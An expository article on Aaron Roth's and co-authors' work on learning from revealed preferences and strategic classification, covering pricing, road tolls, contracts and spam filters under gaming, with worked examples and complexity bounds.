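# Aaron Roth on strategic classification and learning from revealed preferences

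## Learning when people respond to the rule

Strategic classification is the problem of using a rule to classify people who have a stake in the outcome and can change the information the rule uses. Banks face it when they score loan applicants, and email providers face it when they filter spam. Learning from revealed preferences is the related problem of predicting or steering people's responses to a price, a toll or some other decision by observing what they choose, without knowing their reasons. Aaron Roth, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, began publishing on learning from revealed preferences in 2012 and later worked with several co-authors to apply its methods to strategic classification.

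A lender might use records of past borrowers to fit a model that predicts repayment from phone use, then score new applicants with it. The past borrowers had no reason to think about the score, but new applicants who learn that frequent calls raise it can make more calls without becoming more likely to repay. Calls then predict repayment less well among the people the lender is scoring. More records from before the score was in use would not help, because the model already described those borrowers correctly.

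*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives a more everyday example. Children from households with many books tend to do well at school, but if a school admitted pupils on that basis, parents could buy books and leave them unread in the attic. This illustrates Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested how much gaming harms prediction in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. They built a smartphone app that mimicked the digital loan products spreading through developing countries and recorded how people used their phones. They offered up to 1,000 shillings to participants whom the app classed as, for instance, high earners. Showing some participants the formula cut the predictive performance of standard models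 by 23% on average, and that of "robust" rules, designed with gaming in mind, by about 8%. In the appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), a later version of the study, the same researchers compare an ordinary rule for predicting income with a robust one. The ordinary rule gave each text message sent a weight of −0.50 and each outgoing call a weight of 0.66. Sending more or fewer texts costs people almost nothing, and the researchers estimate that changing the number of calls costs about fourteen times as much. The robust rule lowered the weight on calls only to 0.53 but shrank the weight on texts to −0.10.

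Firms often deal with gaming by keeping the rule secret and periodically refitting it to new data. But secrets leak, and Björkegren and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees the firm and its customers will stop adjusting to each other. In their simulations, this process could converge slowly or not at all. Alternatively, the firm can account for people's responses when it chooses the rule, which requires some model of how people respond.

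### Leaders, followers and best responses

The usual account comes from game theory and uses a Stackelberg game, in which one player, the leader, commits to an action, and another player, the follower, sees it and then acts. The follower plays a best response, the action that gives her the highest utility given what the leader has done. A lender who publishes a score is a leader, and the applicants are followers. The leader should judge each possible action by its results after the followers respond, so a score that fits honest applicants perfectly may be a worse choice than a cruder one that is hard to game.

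In *Watch and Learn*, Roth, Ullman and Wu (2015) work through a small example in which a shop sells one good at a price of p per unit to a buyer who values x units at √x. She keeps buying until a little more would be worth no more to her than it costs, which happens at 1/(4p²) units. Each unit costs the shopkeeper 1 to produce, so his profit is (p − 1)/(4p²). His best price is 2, which earns him 1/16. He earns nothing at a price of 1 and 3/64 at a price of 4.

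A shopkeeper can do this sum only if he knows that the buyer's taste follows a square root, and no real shopkeeper knows that. He sets a price, then sees what the buyer purchases and how much profit he makes. Economists say that her purchase reveals her preferences, because it shows that at those prices she liked this bundle at least as well as any other option she had. A single purchase does not reveal her utility function, so the shopkeeper still has to guess what she would buy at other prices. But he can change the price and watch again. Roth and his co-authors call this revealed preferences feedback, and throughout their work they study how much a leader can achieve with it.

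### Searching with values alone

The shopkeeper wants to find the price that maximizes his profit, but he does not know how profit varies with price. Each experiment tells him his profit at one price, but not whether raising or lowering the price slightly would increase it. Computer scientists call this bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit", a slot machine whose payout a gambler discovers only by playing.

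Whether such a search can succeed depends on the shape of the curve. A convex function is shaped like a bowl, so any local minimum is also the global one. A concave function is shaped like an upside-down bowl, so the same is true of maxima. Lattimore (2024), in *Bandit Convex Optimisation*, describes a simple way to find the minimum of a convex function using only its values. The searcher starts with an interval that contains the minimum and evaluates the function one third and two thirds of the way along. If the value at the second point is at least as high as at the first, the function cannot fall any lower to the right of the second point, so the searcher can discard the right-hand third. Otherwise, the searcher can discard the left-hand third. Each round keeps two thirds of the interval, so ten rounds narrow it to less than 2% of its original width. If the function is not too steep, every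 remaining point is nearly as good as the best one.

When measurements are noisy, a chance error in one could make the searcher throw away the wrong third. To guard against this, the searcher measures at three points instead of two and repeats the measurements until the difference between them is too large to be due to chance.

The step that discards a third is invalid for a function of arbitrary shape. Two values can't rule out a narrow dip somewhere else, so the searcher has to check everywhere. That is tedious but possible with a single price. With 20 goods and ten candidate prices for each, there are 10²⁰ price lists to try.

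Even in the one-good example, the shop's profit is not concave in the price, because above a price of 3 the curve becomes convex and flattens into a long tail. The search by thirds would still find the maximum, since the curve has a single peak. With many goods, as Roth and colleagues observe, profit is still not concave in the prices, and general methods for concave functions come with no guarantee. Lattimore writes that many real problems are not convex, and that long experience with methods that follow the slope suggests this may matter less in practice than it seems. But Roth and his co-authors wanted proofs, which depend heavily on the function's shape.

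### What was known before

Economists had studied the link between purchases and tastes since Paul Samuelson's work of 1938. In the 1960s Afriat proved that if some utility function that rises with each good can explain a finite list of purchases, then so can a concave, piecewise linear one. The theorem shows when past purchases are consistent with maximising utility, but it is little use for predicting future ones. Beigman and Vohra showed in 2006 that without some restriction on tastes, no finite number of observations is enough for accurate prediction in general.

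*Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (Zadimoghaddam and Roth, 2012) therefore considers only buyers with linear utility, for whom each good has a fixed value per unit, and buyers whose utility is a sum of concave functions, one for each good. In the linear case, the algorithm maintains a lower and an upper bound on the relative value of every pair of goods. If the buyer takes a larger share of the available bread than of the available cheese on a day when bread costs twice as much, bread must be worth at least twice as much to her. After enough days, the bounds are tight enough to predict nearly all her purchases. For n goods, the number of days required grows roughly as n² log n at a fixed accuracy, provided future prices and budgets come from the same distribution as past ones.

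*Online Learning and Profit Maximization from Revealed Preferences* (Amin, Cummings and colleagues, 2014), which Roth also co-wrote, replaces that paper's passive observer with a merchant who sets prices to make a profit. The buyer has linear utility and a fixed budget. She spends the whole budget, so revenue is the same whatever she buys, and the merchant gains by steering her towards goods that are cheap to produce. He starts with every price at the maximum and lowers the prices of goods she doesn't buy. If she buys only bread when bread and cheese both cost 1, and switches once cheese falls to 0.5, then cheese is worth half as much to her as bread. The number of price changes he needs grows only in proportion to the number of goods, n. A second algorithm then computes the best prices from the values he has learned, and over T rounds his average profit falls short of the optimum by an amount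 of order n²/T.

This works because a linear utility function has only one number per good. The merchant can learn everything about the buyer that matters for his prices and then optimize them, even though profit is not concave in prices. Unlike real shoppers, a buyer with linear utility never tires of bread, and will take all the bread on offer before buying the next good on her list. Roth and colleagues later described the technique as "quite specialized to linear utility functions", with no easy extension to others.

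Researchers who studied the gaming of classifiers had meanwhile assumed a much better informed leader. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, modeled an email provider as the leader and all senders, honest and dishonest, as a single follower. The sender wants mail to get through but incurs a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between the original message and the altered one. If the filter adds up weighted features of a message, the sender's best response is to shift every message along the direction of the filter's weights. The provider can write that shift into the training problem and, for suitable loss functions, look for a good solution with standard software.

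They tried this on four collections of email, training each filter on 400 messages from the oldest part and testing it on later mail. Two of their three Stackelberg filters clearly beat the ordinary methods on three collections. On the fourth, which covered only about three months, most methods did about equally well. The test is limited as evidence about gaming because the later spammers were responding to the filters in use at the time and had never encountered the ones being compared.

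Hardt and colleagues treated each person as a separate follower. Their two players are Jury, who publishes a classifier, and Contestant, who starts with some true features and changes them if the change costs less than a favourable decision is worth. Their main result concerns "separable" costs, where the cost of a change is a score for the new features minus a score for the old ones. Jury's best strategy is then to set a higher threshold. Suppose that families will buy up to 20 books to get a child into a school, and that the school wants families who would own at least 50 anyway. The school should require 70. A family with 50 books buys 20 more and gets in, while a family with 45 would need 25 more and so buys none. For arbitrary costs, even finding a classifier close to the best is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

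Their experiment used 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. Once spammers gamed even a little, their classifier outperformed a support vector machine, a standard method, using a cost function that the researchers had deliberately made somewhat inaccurate. However, the researchers simulated the spammers' responses, based on costs they had chosen themselves.

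In both lines of work on classifiers, the learner (whoever trains the classifier) has to know what manipulation costs and needs a sample of features from before anyone manipulated them. Hardt and colleagues require labelled examples drawn from the distribution of true features, and require the whole distribution only in an idealized version of their game. These requirements are demanding. To estimate the cost of altering dozens of phone habits, Björkegren and colleagues paid participants in Kenya randomly varied sums to change one habit at a time, in a phase that ran to the study's nineteenth week. A survey was cheaper and cruder, though perhaps good enough for some purposes. Under the team's model of behaviour, a disclosed rule for guessing income would have an average error of $3.59 with costs from the experiment and $3.64 with costs from the survey, compared with $3.88 for the ordinary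 rule.

### Roth's two papers

Roth and his co-authors asked what a leader can do without any of this knowledge, first for prices and then for classifiers. *Watch and Learn*, which Roth wrote with Jonathan Ullman and Zhiwei Steven Wu, appeared online in April 2015 and at STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, in 2016. The leader may be a retailer with many goods, an authority that sets road tolls or an employer who writes a contract. The buyer's utility function no longer has to be linear, though the proofs still put conditions on her tastes. To get around the awkward shape of the profit curve, Roth, Ullman and Wu treat profit as a function of what the buyer buys instead of the prices.

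Jinshuo Dong, Roth, Zachary Schutzman, Bo Waggoner and Wu turned to classifiers in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, which appeared online in October 2017 and at the economics and computation conference EC in 2018. Their learner publishes a classifier, a person arrives with features she may have altered, and the learner then finds out her true class. The learner never sees her original features or what it cost her to change them, and these costs can vary between people. Dong and colleagues identify cost functions for which the learner's loss is still convex, so the learner can search for a good classifier using bandit feedback. Like *Watch and Learn*, the paper consists of theorems and proofs, with no experiments.

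Only the second paper is about gaming. A shopper who buys less when the price goes up, or a driver who avoids a toll road, is not misleading anyone, and the retailer or road authority directly observes the behaviour it cares about. The lender wants to know whether the applicant will repay, and has to judge this from features that the applicant has had a chance to alter.

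## Finding the best prices or tolls when preferences are unknown

### From prices to quantities

When a customer values x units at √x, the shopkeeper's profit is not concave in his price. Roth and colleagues remove this difficulty by writing profit as a function of quantity instead. The customer buys x units when the price is 1/(2√x), so the shopkeeper receives √x/2 and, after paying 1 to produce each unit, keeps √x/2 − x. This profit is concave in x and peaks at x = 1/16, which again means a price of 2. Prices above 3, where the original profit curve is not concave, correspond to quantities below 1/36.

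Let v(x) be the buyer's value for a bundle x, which lists the quantity of each of several goods, and let c(x) be the cost of producing it. Her utility is v(x) minus what she pays. To sell her x, the seller can price each good at its marginal value, which is what a little more of it would be worth to her if she already had x. These prices form the gradient of v, written ∇v(x). At these prices she gains nothing by buying slightly more or less of any good, and because v is concave, no other bundle is better either.

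Other prices may sell the same bundle if there is a limit on what the buyer can purchase. If the shopkeeper's customer can take at most one unit, she will take it at any price up to 1/2. Roth and colleagues prove that, among the prices that sell a given bundle, those equal to the marginal values always bring in the most revenue. The most the seller can earn from the bundle x is therefore ∇v(x)·x − c(x), where the dot means multiplying each price by its quantity and adding the results.

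This formula is not always concave. For example, a buyer who values x units at 1 − e^(−x) brings in revenue of xe^(−x), which is convex beyond 2 units. Roth and colleagues therefore assume that the buyer's valuation is homogeneous: multiplying every quantity by t multiplies her value by t^k, for some fixed degree k. For √x the degree is 1/2, so four times the quantity is worth twice as much. Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions then gives ∇v(x)·x = k·v(x), so revenue is a fixed share of the buyer's value. Profit becomes k·v(x) − c(x), which is concave whenever v is concave and c is convex.

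The method also needs v to be strongly concave, which means that it curves by at least some minimum amount everywhere. A small change in price then causes only a limited change in purchases. This excludes the linear buyer whom Amin and colleagues studied, who can switch from all bread to all cheese when a price moves by a penny. Two families of valuations that economists often use do qualify:

- Constant elasticity of substitution (CES): v(x) = (α₁x₁^ρ + … + α_d x_d^ρ)^β, with positive α's and β, ρ between 0 and 1, and ρβ below 1. The degree is ρβ.
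- Cobb-Douglas: v(x) = x₁^α₁ × … × x_d^α_d, with positive exponents that add up to less than 1. The degree is their sum. Here quantities also have to stay above some minimum, because the curvature in one good fades as the amount of another approaches zero.

Roth and colleagues consider most of their assumptions "comparatively mild" but concede that homogeneity is more restrictive.

### Steering the buyer to a chosen bundle

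The seller can still only set prices and observe what the buyer purchases. A procedure called LearnPrice finds prices at which she buys approximately a given target bundle. He starts every price at zero. After each purchase, he raises the price of any good she bought too much of and lowers the price of any good she bought too little of, by a fixed step size times the difference between the amount she bought and the target amount. He never lets a price fall below zero, and he scales the whole list down if it exceeds a cap. After a set number of rounds, he averages all the price lists he has tried.

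Suppose the buyer values x units of bread and y units of cheese at √x + √y, and the seller wants her to buy 0.16 units of bread and 0.25 of cheese. He charges 1 for bread and 2 for cheese, and she buys 0.25 units of bread and 0.0625 of cheese. With a step size of 2, he raises the price of bread by 2 × 0.09, to 1.18, and cuts the price of cheese by 2 × 0.1875, to 1.625. She now buys about 0.18 units of bread and 0.095 of cheese, which is closer to the target for both goods. She would buy the target amounts at prices of 1.25 for bread and 1 for cheese.

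In this example the price of bread has no effect on how much cheese she buys. For most buyers it does, so correcting one gap could open another. To prove that the procedure still works, Roth and colleagues use a function g(p), which is the buyer's utility from her best purchase at prices p plus the cost of the target bundle at those prices. She could always buy the target, in which case the payments cancel and the sum is her value for the target. So g(p) is never lower than that value, and equals it exactly when the target is her best purchase. The right prices therefore minimize g. For the shopkeeper with a target of 1/16, g(p) is 1/(4p) + p/16, which reaches its minimum of 1/4 at a price of 2.

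If the price of bread rises by a penny, the target bundle costs a penny more for each unit of bread in it, and the buyer's utility falls by a penny for each unit she is buying. She may also change her purchases a little, but since they were already the best available, this hardly affects her utility. The slope of g in the price of bread is therefore the target quantity minus the quantity she buys. The seller cannot calculate g, because it depends on her valuation, but he can calculate its slope from each purchase. Since g is convex, small steps downhill lead to its minimum.

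The function g is the Lagrangian dual of the problem of maximizing v(x) without exceeding the target quantity of any good. Each good's price is the charge for exceeding its target. The gap between the target and purchased quantities is a subgradient of g. Subgradients generalize slope to points where a function has a kink.

Strong concavity also guarantees that prices that nearly minimize g lead to a purchase close to the target. To get within a distance ε of the target, the seller has to bring g within about ε² of its minimum, and the number of descent steps grows with the inverse square of that gap. With d goods and bounded marginal values, this takes about d/ε⁴ rounds, so halving ε takes 16 times as many. For a valuation like √x, which is infinitely steep at zero, the number of rounds is still polynomial, but with a higher power of 1/ε.

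### Searching over bundles

The seller can now measure the profit from any bundle by running LearnPrice until the buyer purchases something close to it. This gives him bandit feedback on a concave function. But the purchased bundle always differs slightly from the target, so each measurement has a small error that repetition may not average out.

Roth and colleagues therefore use an optimizer that can tolerate such errors, from *Escaping the Local Minima via Simulated Annealing* (Belloni, Liang and colleagues, 2015). It takes a random walk through the set of bundles, at each step drawing a random line through the current point and picking a new point on that line, with better points more likely. This preference for better points is weak at first and grows stronger, so the walk can leave a small false peak early and later settles near the true one. For d goods, it takes about d^4.5 evaluations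 to come within α of the best profit, and each evaluation may be wrong by up to α/d. The search stays slightly inside the set of possible bundles, where only one price list sells each bundle. This prevents LearnPrice from settling on prices that are needlessly low.

The same two loops work for any Stackelberg game in which the leader's payoff is concave when written in terms of the follower's action x, and the follower's utility is a strongly concave function of x, minus p·x, where p is the leader's action. The optimizer tries about d^4.5 targets, and each takes d/ε⁴ rounds with ε at roughly α/d, so the leader needs about d^9.5/α⁴ observations, ignoring logarithms and constants.

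For ten goods and an α of 0.1, the formula gives about 3 × 10¹³ observations, which would take a seller who changed his prices every second about a million years. Trying every combination of ten possible prices for each good would take only 10¹⁰ rounds. The method needs fewer rounds than this grid search when there are many goods. For 100 goods, the formula gives 10²³, while the grid search takes 10¹⁰⁰. The formula is a worst-case guarantee, and the method might do much better with real buyers, but the theorem doesn't show that a seller could find good prices in a practical amount of time. Its importance is theoretical, since it shows that the number of observations needed does not grow exponentially with the number of goods.

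If the buyer always buys exactly what is best for her, the seller can find the prices that lead to a target purchase much faster. He keeps track of a region that contains the right prices and posts the prices at its centre. The difference between the target and what she buys rules out all the prices on one side of the centre. He draws the smallest ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, around the remaining prices and repeats. As in the search by thirds, each extra digit of accuracy takes a roughly fixed number of rounds. The whole method takes a number of rounds equal to d^6.5 times a power of the logarithm of 1/α. For ten goods, d^6.5 is about 3 million, and a constant of 100 in the algorithm raises this to 300 million before the logarithms are included.

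Optimizers for bandit feedback have improved since 2015. *Online Newton Method for Bandit Convex Optimisation* (Fokkema, van der Hoeven and colleagues, 2024) describes one that loses at most about d^3.5 × √n in total over n rounds, which is less than α per round once n exceeds about d⁷/α². But it requires exactly convex functions, and errors from LearnPrice can make a function non-convex.

The slower version of the method, which uses d^9.5/α⁴ observations, works even if the buyer always falls short of her best possible utility by up to ζ, in whatever way is worst for the seller. However, the accuracy α cannot be smaller than roughly d√ζ, with the other constants set to 1. With ten goods, a seller who wants an accuracy of 0.1 needs a buyer whose mistakes reduce her utility by no more than about 0.0001. The guarantee does not cover a patient buyer who deliberately distorts her purchases to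 influence future prices, a problem that *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) addresses.

### Tolls and contracts

Roth and colleagues show that a city setting road tolls can treat its thousands of drivers as a single follower. Each road takes longer the more traffic it carries, and the city doesn't know by how much. Drivers choose the route with the lowest sum of travel time and toll, until none can gain by switching. It is a classical result that the resulting traffic flow minimizes the sum of a "potential function", which depends on the flow and the delays, and the tolls times the flow. This problem has the same form as that of a buyer maximizing her value minus her payment.

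Suppose two roads connect a suburb to the centre. Road A takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it, and road B takes 0.8 hours plus 0.2 times the share of drivers who use it. Without tolls, five sixths of the drivers take road A, and everyone travels for 50 minutes. The average travel time would be lowest, at 42 minutes, if the drivers split evenly, and a toll on road A worth 24 minutes of a driver's time would produce that split. A city that knows neither formula can pick an even split as its target, see that road A is too busy, and raise the toll there until the traffic matches the target. It can then measure the total travel time and try another target.

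Total travel time may not be convex in the tolls, but it is convex in the flow if each road's delay is a convex function of its traffic. LearnPrice also requires every delay to rise at a minimum rate as traffic increases. It doesn't require homogeneity here, because the city cares about travel time and not about revenue. For m roads, the bound is about m^11.5/α⁴ observations. The exponent is higher than for prices because some quantities the general theorem treats as constants grow with the number of roads.

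Bhaskar, Ligett and colleagues (2014), in *Achieving Target Equilibria in Network Routing Games without Knowing the Latency Functions*, had already shown how to find tolls that produce a given flow. Their method requires delays to have a known simple form, such as a low-degree polynomial, and does not determine which flow to aim for. Barman, Bhaskar and Swamy (2015) proved in *Computing Optimal Tolls in Routing Games without Knowing the Latency Functions* that traffic counts alone are not enough to determine the best flow. If road A took 1.2x hours and road B always took one hour, drivers would split exactly as in the example above at every possible toll, yet the best share for road A would be 5/12 instead of a half. Barman and colleagues showed that the city can find the best tolls if it also observes total travel time, a result Roth's team reached independently.

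The problem is far easier if the city can measure the delay on each road, for example with sensors, instead of only the total travel time. Cui, Fazel and Du (2024), in *Learning Optimal Tax Design in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, assume that the city has these measurements and can set tolls that vary with traffic. Their method needs only about βF²/ε observations for F roads and an accuracy of ε, where β limits how sharply the delays can change. For ten roads and an accuracy of 0.1, this is about 1,000β observations, compared with 3 × 10¹⁵ from the formula of Roth and colleagues.

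In the third application, an employer pays a worker for several kinds of output, at a fixed rate per unit of each kind. The worker decides how much to aim for, given what the effort costs him. Luck also affects his output, and the employer sees only the output. If aiming for x units costs the worker x²/2, he aims for p units when the rate is p, and an employer who values each unit at 1 does best by paying 1/2 per unit.

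An employer who doesn't know the cost of effort can again choose a target, then raise the rate for any kind of output that falls short and lower the rate for any that exceeds it. Bad luck will sometimes make him raise a rate that was already high enough, but luck averages out to zero, so his adjustments are right on average and the errors cancel over enough small steps. He then keeps the final rates for many rounds to measure how much he earns with them. If the cost of effort is homogeneous and strongly convex, the bound is again about d^9.5/α⁴ observations.

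### A different buyer every round

The pricing method assumes that the same buyer returns every round with the same tastes. In their conclusion, Roth and colleagues single out the more natural case in which each round brings a new buyer from an unknown population. They thought this case would probably need new techniques, because the average purchase need not maximize any well-behaved utility function, even if every buyer maximizes a concave one.

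*Multidimensional Dynamic Pricing for Welfare Maximization* (Roth, Slivkins and colleagues, 2017) solves a version of this problem for buyers whose utility is value minus payment. Let V(x) be the most value that can be created by dividing goods among the different types of buyer when the average bundle per buyer is x. If prices lead buyers to purchase x on average, each type buys exactly what it would receive in this ideal division. The average purchase at prices p therefore maximizes V(x) − p·x. Because V is concave, LearnPrice can steer the average purchase. A single buyer's purchase is an unreliable guide to that average, but the errors cancel over many rounds.

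Profit remains a problem when buyers' valuations have different degrees of homogeneity, because revenue can no longer be written as k·v(x) with a single k. Roth, Slivkins and colleagues instead maximized welfare, which is the buyers' value minus the cost of production. Welfare is concave in the average bundle even without assuming homogeneity.

With unlimited supply, the seller could maximize welfare by charging what each good costs to produce. The shopkeeper would charge 1, and each √x buyer would take a quarter of a unit. But if he can restock only a ninth of a unit per buyer, he has to charge 1.5 to keep demand within supply, and he cannot calculate that price without knowing the buyers' tastes. Roth, Slivkins and colleagues therefore limit the average purchase of each good.

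The seller never observes welfare because he doesn't know what the goods are worth to buyers. He therefore can't use the random walk over bundles, which requires the value of the objective at each point. But at prices that lead to a given average purchase, one more unit of a good is worth its price to buyers, so the slope of welfare is the price minus the production cost. If the shopkeeper charges 2 for a good that costs 1 to produce, selling slightly more adds to welfare at a rate of 1 per unit. Once LearnPrice has found the prices for one bundle, the seller knows which direction to move in to find a better one.

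The 2017 paper also covers goods that come only in whole units, for buyers who each want a single item. Such a buyer switches abruptly from tea to coffee when the price difference crosses some threshold, which violates strong concavity. The paper solves this by adding random noise to the prices. Someone who slightly prefers tea will then buy coffee on days when it happens to be cheap, and the chance that she does so changes smoothly as the underlying prices change. On average she behaves like a buyer with a strongly concave valuation. The noise reduces welfare, but the seller can make this loss as small as he likes by using less noise, which requires more rounds. For these buyers the method assumes nothing about tastes except an upper limit on what any item is worth.

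The number of rounds is polynomial in the number of goods, but the polynomial's degree is so high that Roth, Slivkins and colleagues call the result "mainly a proof of concept". Their techniques extend to maximizing revenue only if all buyers have homogeneous valuations of the same degree, and they left open whether a weaker assumption would be enough.

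## Training a classifier on features that people have altered

In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, a learner such as an email provider meets a new sender in every round, much as the seller in the 2017 pricing paper met a new buyer. But Dong and colleagues let the senders change over time in any way that doesn't depend on what the provider has done so far, rather than assuming that they come from a fixed population.

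### One round

1. The provider publishes a list of weights β, one for each of d features. A message with features x gets the score ⟨x, β⟩, which means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. A positive score marks the message as legitimate.
2. A sender arrives with true features x and a true label y, which is +1 for a legitimate message and −1 for spam.
3. A spammer reports the features x̂ that maximize her score minus her manipulation cost, the cost of changing x into x̂. A legitimate sender reports x unchanged.
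4. The provider sees x̂, then learns y and suffers a loss.

The provider never sees a spammer's true features or her manipulation cost, and altering a message doesn't change its label. The last step is difficult because the provider has to find out whether a message was spam even if it blocked it. This would be harder for a lender, which never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

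Dong and colleagues consider two standard losses. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y × score), is zero when the score is on the correct side by at least 1. Each misclassified message has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the total is never less than the number of mistakes. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y × score)), is a smoother version.

They judge the provider by its Stackelberg regret over n rounds:

R = Σₜ c(x̂ₜ(βₜ), yₜ, βₜ) − min_β Σₜ c(x̂ₜ(β), yₜ, β)

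Here c is the loss and x̂ₜ(β) is what sender t would report if the weights were β. The first sum is the provider's actual loss. The second is the loss of the best fixed classifier, with every spammer responding to that classifier instead of the one she faced. The provider can't calculate the second sum, since it never finds out what the spammers would have done, but a proof can still bound the difference between the two sums. Research on security games used the same measure in 2015, though Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019), in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, credit Dong and colleagues with the formal definition.

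### A spammer with one feature

Suppose each message has a single feature, and changing it from x to x̂ costs a spammer ½(x̂ − x)². Raising the feature by one unit adds β to her score, and the marginal cost of raising it is x̂ − x. She raises it until the two are equal, at x̂ = x + β, which gives her a score of βx + β².

A spammer whose true feature is −2 therefore scores β² − 2β, and the provider's hinge loss is (1 − β)²:

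| Weight β | Reported feature | Score | Loss | Loss if she reported −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

A larger weight on the feature separates spam from other mail more sharply, but it also leads to more manipulation. If there is also a legitimate sender whose feature is 0.5, the provider's loss on her is 1 − β/2 until β reaches 2, and zero after that. A provider that ignored gaming would choose β = 2 and expect no loss from either sender, but would lose 1 on the spammer. The best weight is 1.25, where the two losses add up to about 0.44. If these two senders alternated, a provider that stayed at 2 would add about 0.56 to its Stackelberg regret with every pair.

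The example assumes that people alter their behaviour in proportion to the reward. When Björkegren and colleagues paid people in Kenya to change their phone habits, the response was roughly proportional to the payment, as expected if costs are quadratic. The researchers call quadratic costs "a reasonable (if imperfect) approximation". People seemed to respond less to penalties than to rewards, but few participants faced penalties.

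### Why the loss is convex

The loss (1 − β)² is convex, so a provider that moves downhill will reach the best weight for this spammer. Dong and colleagues prove that the same holds for many features and a broad family of costs. Let f(w) be the cost of changing the features by w, where w = x̂ − x. They require that

- every change costs something, so f(w) is positive unless w is zero;
- f is convex; and
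- f is homogeneous of some degree r greater than 1, so doubling every change multiplies the cost by 2^r.

Squared distance meets these conditions with r = 2, and so does any norm (a general measure of length) raised to a power above 1. Some features can be easier to alter than others, and each spammer can have her own f. But the cost depends only on the size and direction of the change, so making one more call a week has the same cost for a spammer whether she currently makes ten or a hundred.

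The proof uses the convex conjugate of f, defined as

f*(β) = max over w of (⟨w, β⟩ − f(w)).

f* is the most a spammer can gain from gaming the classifier, minus the cost of altering her features. If the cost is ½w², she chooses w = β and gains ½β². For any fixed alteration w, her net gain is a linear function of β. She picks the best alteration for the current weights, so f* is the maximum of these linear functions at each β, which makes it convex.

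The provider's loss depends on ⟨w, β⟩, the full amount that gaming adds to the score, and not on the spammer's net gain. Two steps connect them. If the weight on a feature rises slightly, her net gain rises in proportion to how much she is already altering that feature, for the same reason that a penny on the price of bread costs a shopper a penny per unit she buys. Her alteration is therefore the gradient of f*. And f* is itself homogeneous, of a degree s that satisfies 1/r + 1/s = 1, so Euler's theorem gives ⟨w, β⟩ = s·f*(β). Roth and colleagues had used that theorem in *Watch and Learn* to turn revenue into a fixed share of the buyer's value. Here it gives the spammer's score:

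⟨x̂, β⟩ = ⟨x, β⟩ + s·f*(β)

In the example, s is 2 and f* is ½β², which gives −2β + β² as before. The first term is linear in β and the second is convex, so the score is convex. For a spammer, the hinge and logistic losses are both convex and never fall as the score rises, so the loss is convex in β too. A sum of convex functions is convex, so the provider's total loss is convex even if no two spammers have the same costs.

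The closer r is to 1, the more strongly spammers respond to the weights. Doubling every weight multiplies the part of the score that comes from gaming by 4 when r is 2, and by 2,048 when r is 1.1. At r = 1, where the cost is a plain norm such as |x̂ − x|, the theorem fails. Each unit of change adds 1 to the spammer's cost and β to her benefit, however much she has already changed. If β is below 1, she changes nothing. If β is above 1, she has no best response, because she can raise her utility without limit. Capping the size of the change at B would keep her report finite, but her score would jump by B as β passed 1, so the score would not be convex.

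The other failure that Dong and colleagues describe occurs when people lose nothing by changing their features. Suppose a spammer loses nothing by moving words from the subject line to the body. If the filter gives the two places different weights, she gains by moving more words, and because features in the model can take any value, even a negative one, there is no limit to how many she can move.

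### Honest senders who don't game

Earlier models usually assumed that everyone games the classifier. Dong and colleagues assume that only spammers do, because the best classifier might otherwise be accurate only if legitimate senders doctored their messages too. In the example above, β = 1 would be perfect if the legitimate sender with a feature of 0.5 also gamed the filter. She would report 1.5 and score 1.5, while the spammer would score −1. But she would have to spend ½ on altering an honest message. If she leaves it alone, she scores 0.5 and the provider has a loss of 0.5.

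*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) defines the "social burden" of a classifier as the average amount that people who deserve a positive decision would have to spend to get one. In Hardt and colleagues' school example, a family with 50 books has to buy 20 more to be admitted, even though the school already wanted to admit such families.

It makes sense to want a filter that honest people don't have to game, but the provider can't simply assume that they won't game it. That assumption is plausible for email, where most people write to their friends without thinking about the filter. It is much less plausible for loans, because an applicant who will repay gains as much from a higher score as one who won't.

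The proof also depends on legitimate senders reporting their true features. Suppose that a legitimate sender with a true feature of 0 gamed the filter, at a cost of ½(x̂ − x)². Her score would be β², and the provider's loss would be max(0, 1 − β²). This loss is 1 at β = 0 but 0 at both −1 and 1, so it isn't convex, because a convex function can't be higher in the middle than at both ends. Gaming always makes the score convex in β, which helps when the loss rises with the score, as it does for spam. For legitimate mail the loss falls as the score rises, so the provider needs a score that is concave or linear, and the score is linear when the sender reports her true features.

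### Learning from one message at a time

Once the loss is convex, the provider can improve its weights by repeatedly taking a small step down the slope of the loss. How it finds the slope depends on who sent the message.

A legitimate sender reports her true features whatever the weights are, so the provider can calculate what its loss, and the slope of that loss, would have been under any classifier. With the hinge loss, the provider adds a small multiple of her features to the weights if her score was below 1, and otherwise leaves the weights unchanged.

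This calculation gives the wrong slope for a spammer. At β = 2 the spammer in the example reports a feature of 0. If the provider took that report as fixed, it would conclude that changing β makes no difference to the loss. The true slope is 2, because a lower weight would also have led her to alter her message less. The provider doesn't know how she would have responded to other weights, so it observes only the loss at the weights she saw, which is called bandit feedback.

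Dong and colleagues estimate the slope from this single number using a method from Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan's *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting* (2005). Before each message arrives, the provider shifts its weights by a small distance δ in a random direction S and publishes the shifted weights. If the message turns out to be spam, the provider estimates the slope as (d/δ) × loss × S.

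With one feature, S is +1 or −1, each with probability one half. If β is 2 and δ is 0.1, the provider publishes either 2.1, with a loss of 1.21, or 1.9, with a loss of 0.81. The estimate is 12.1 in the first case and −8.1 in the second. Both are far off, and the second would lead the provider to move β in the wrong direction, but their average is 2, the correct value.

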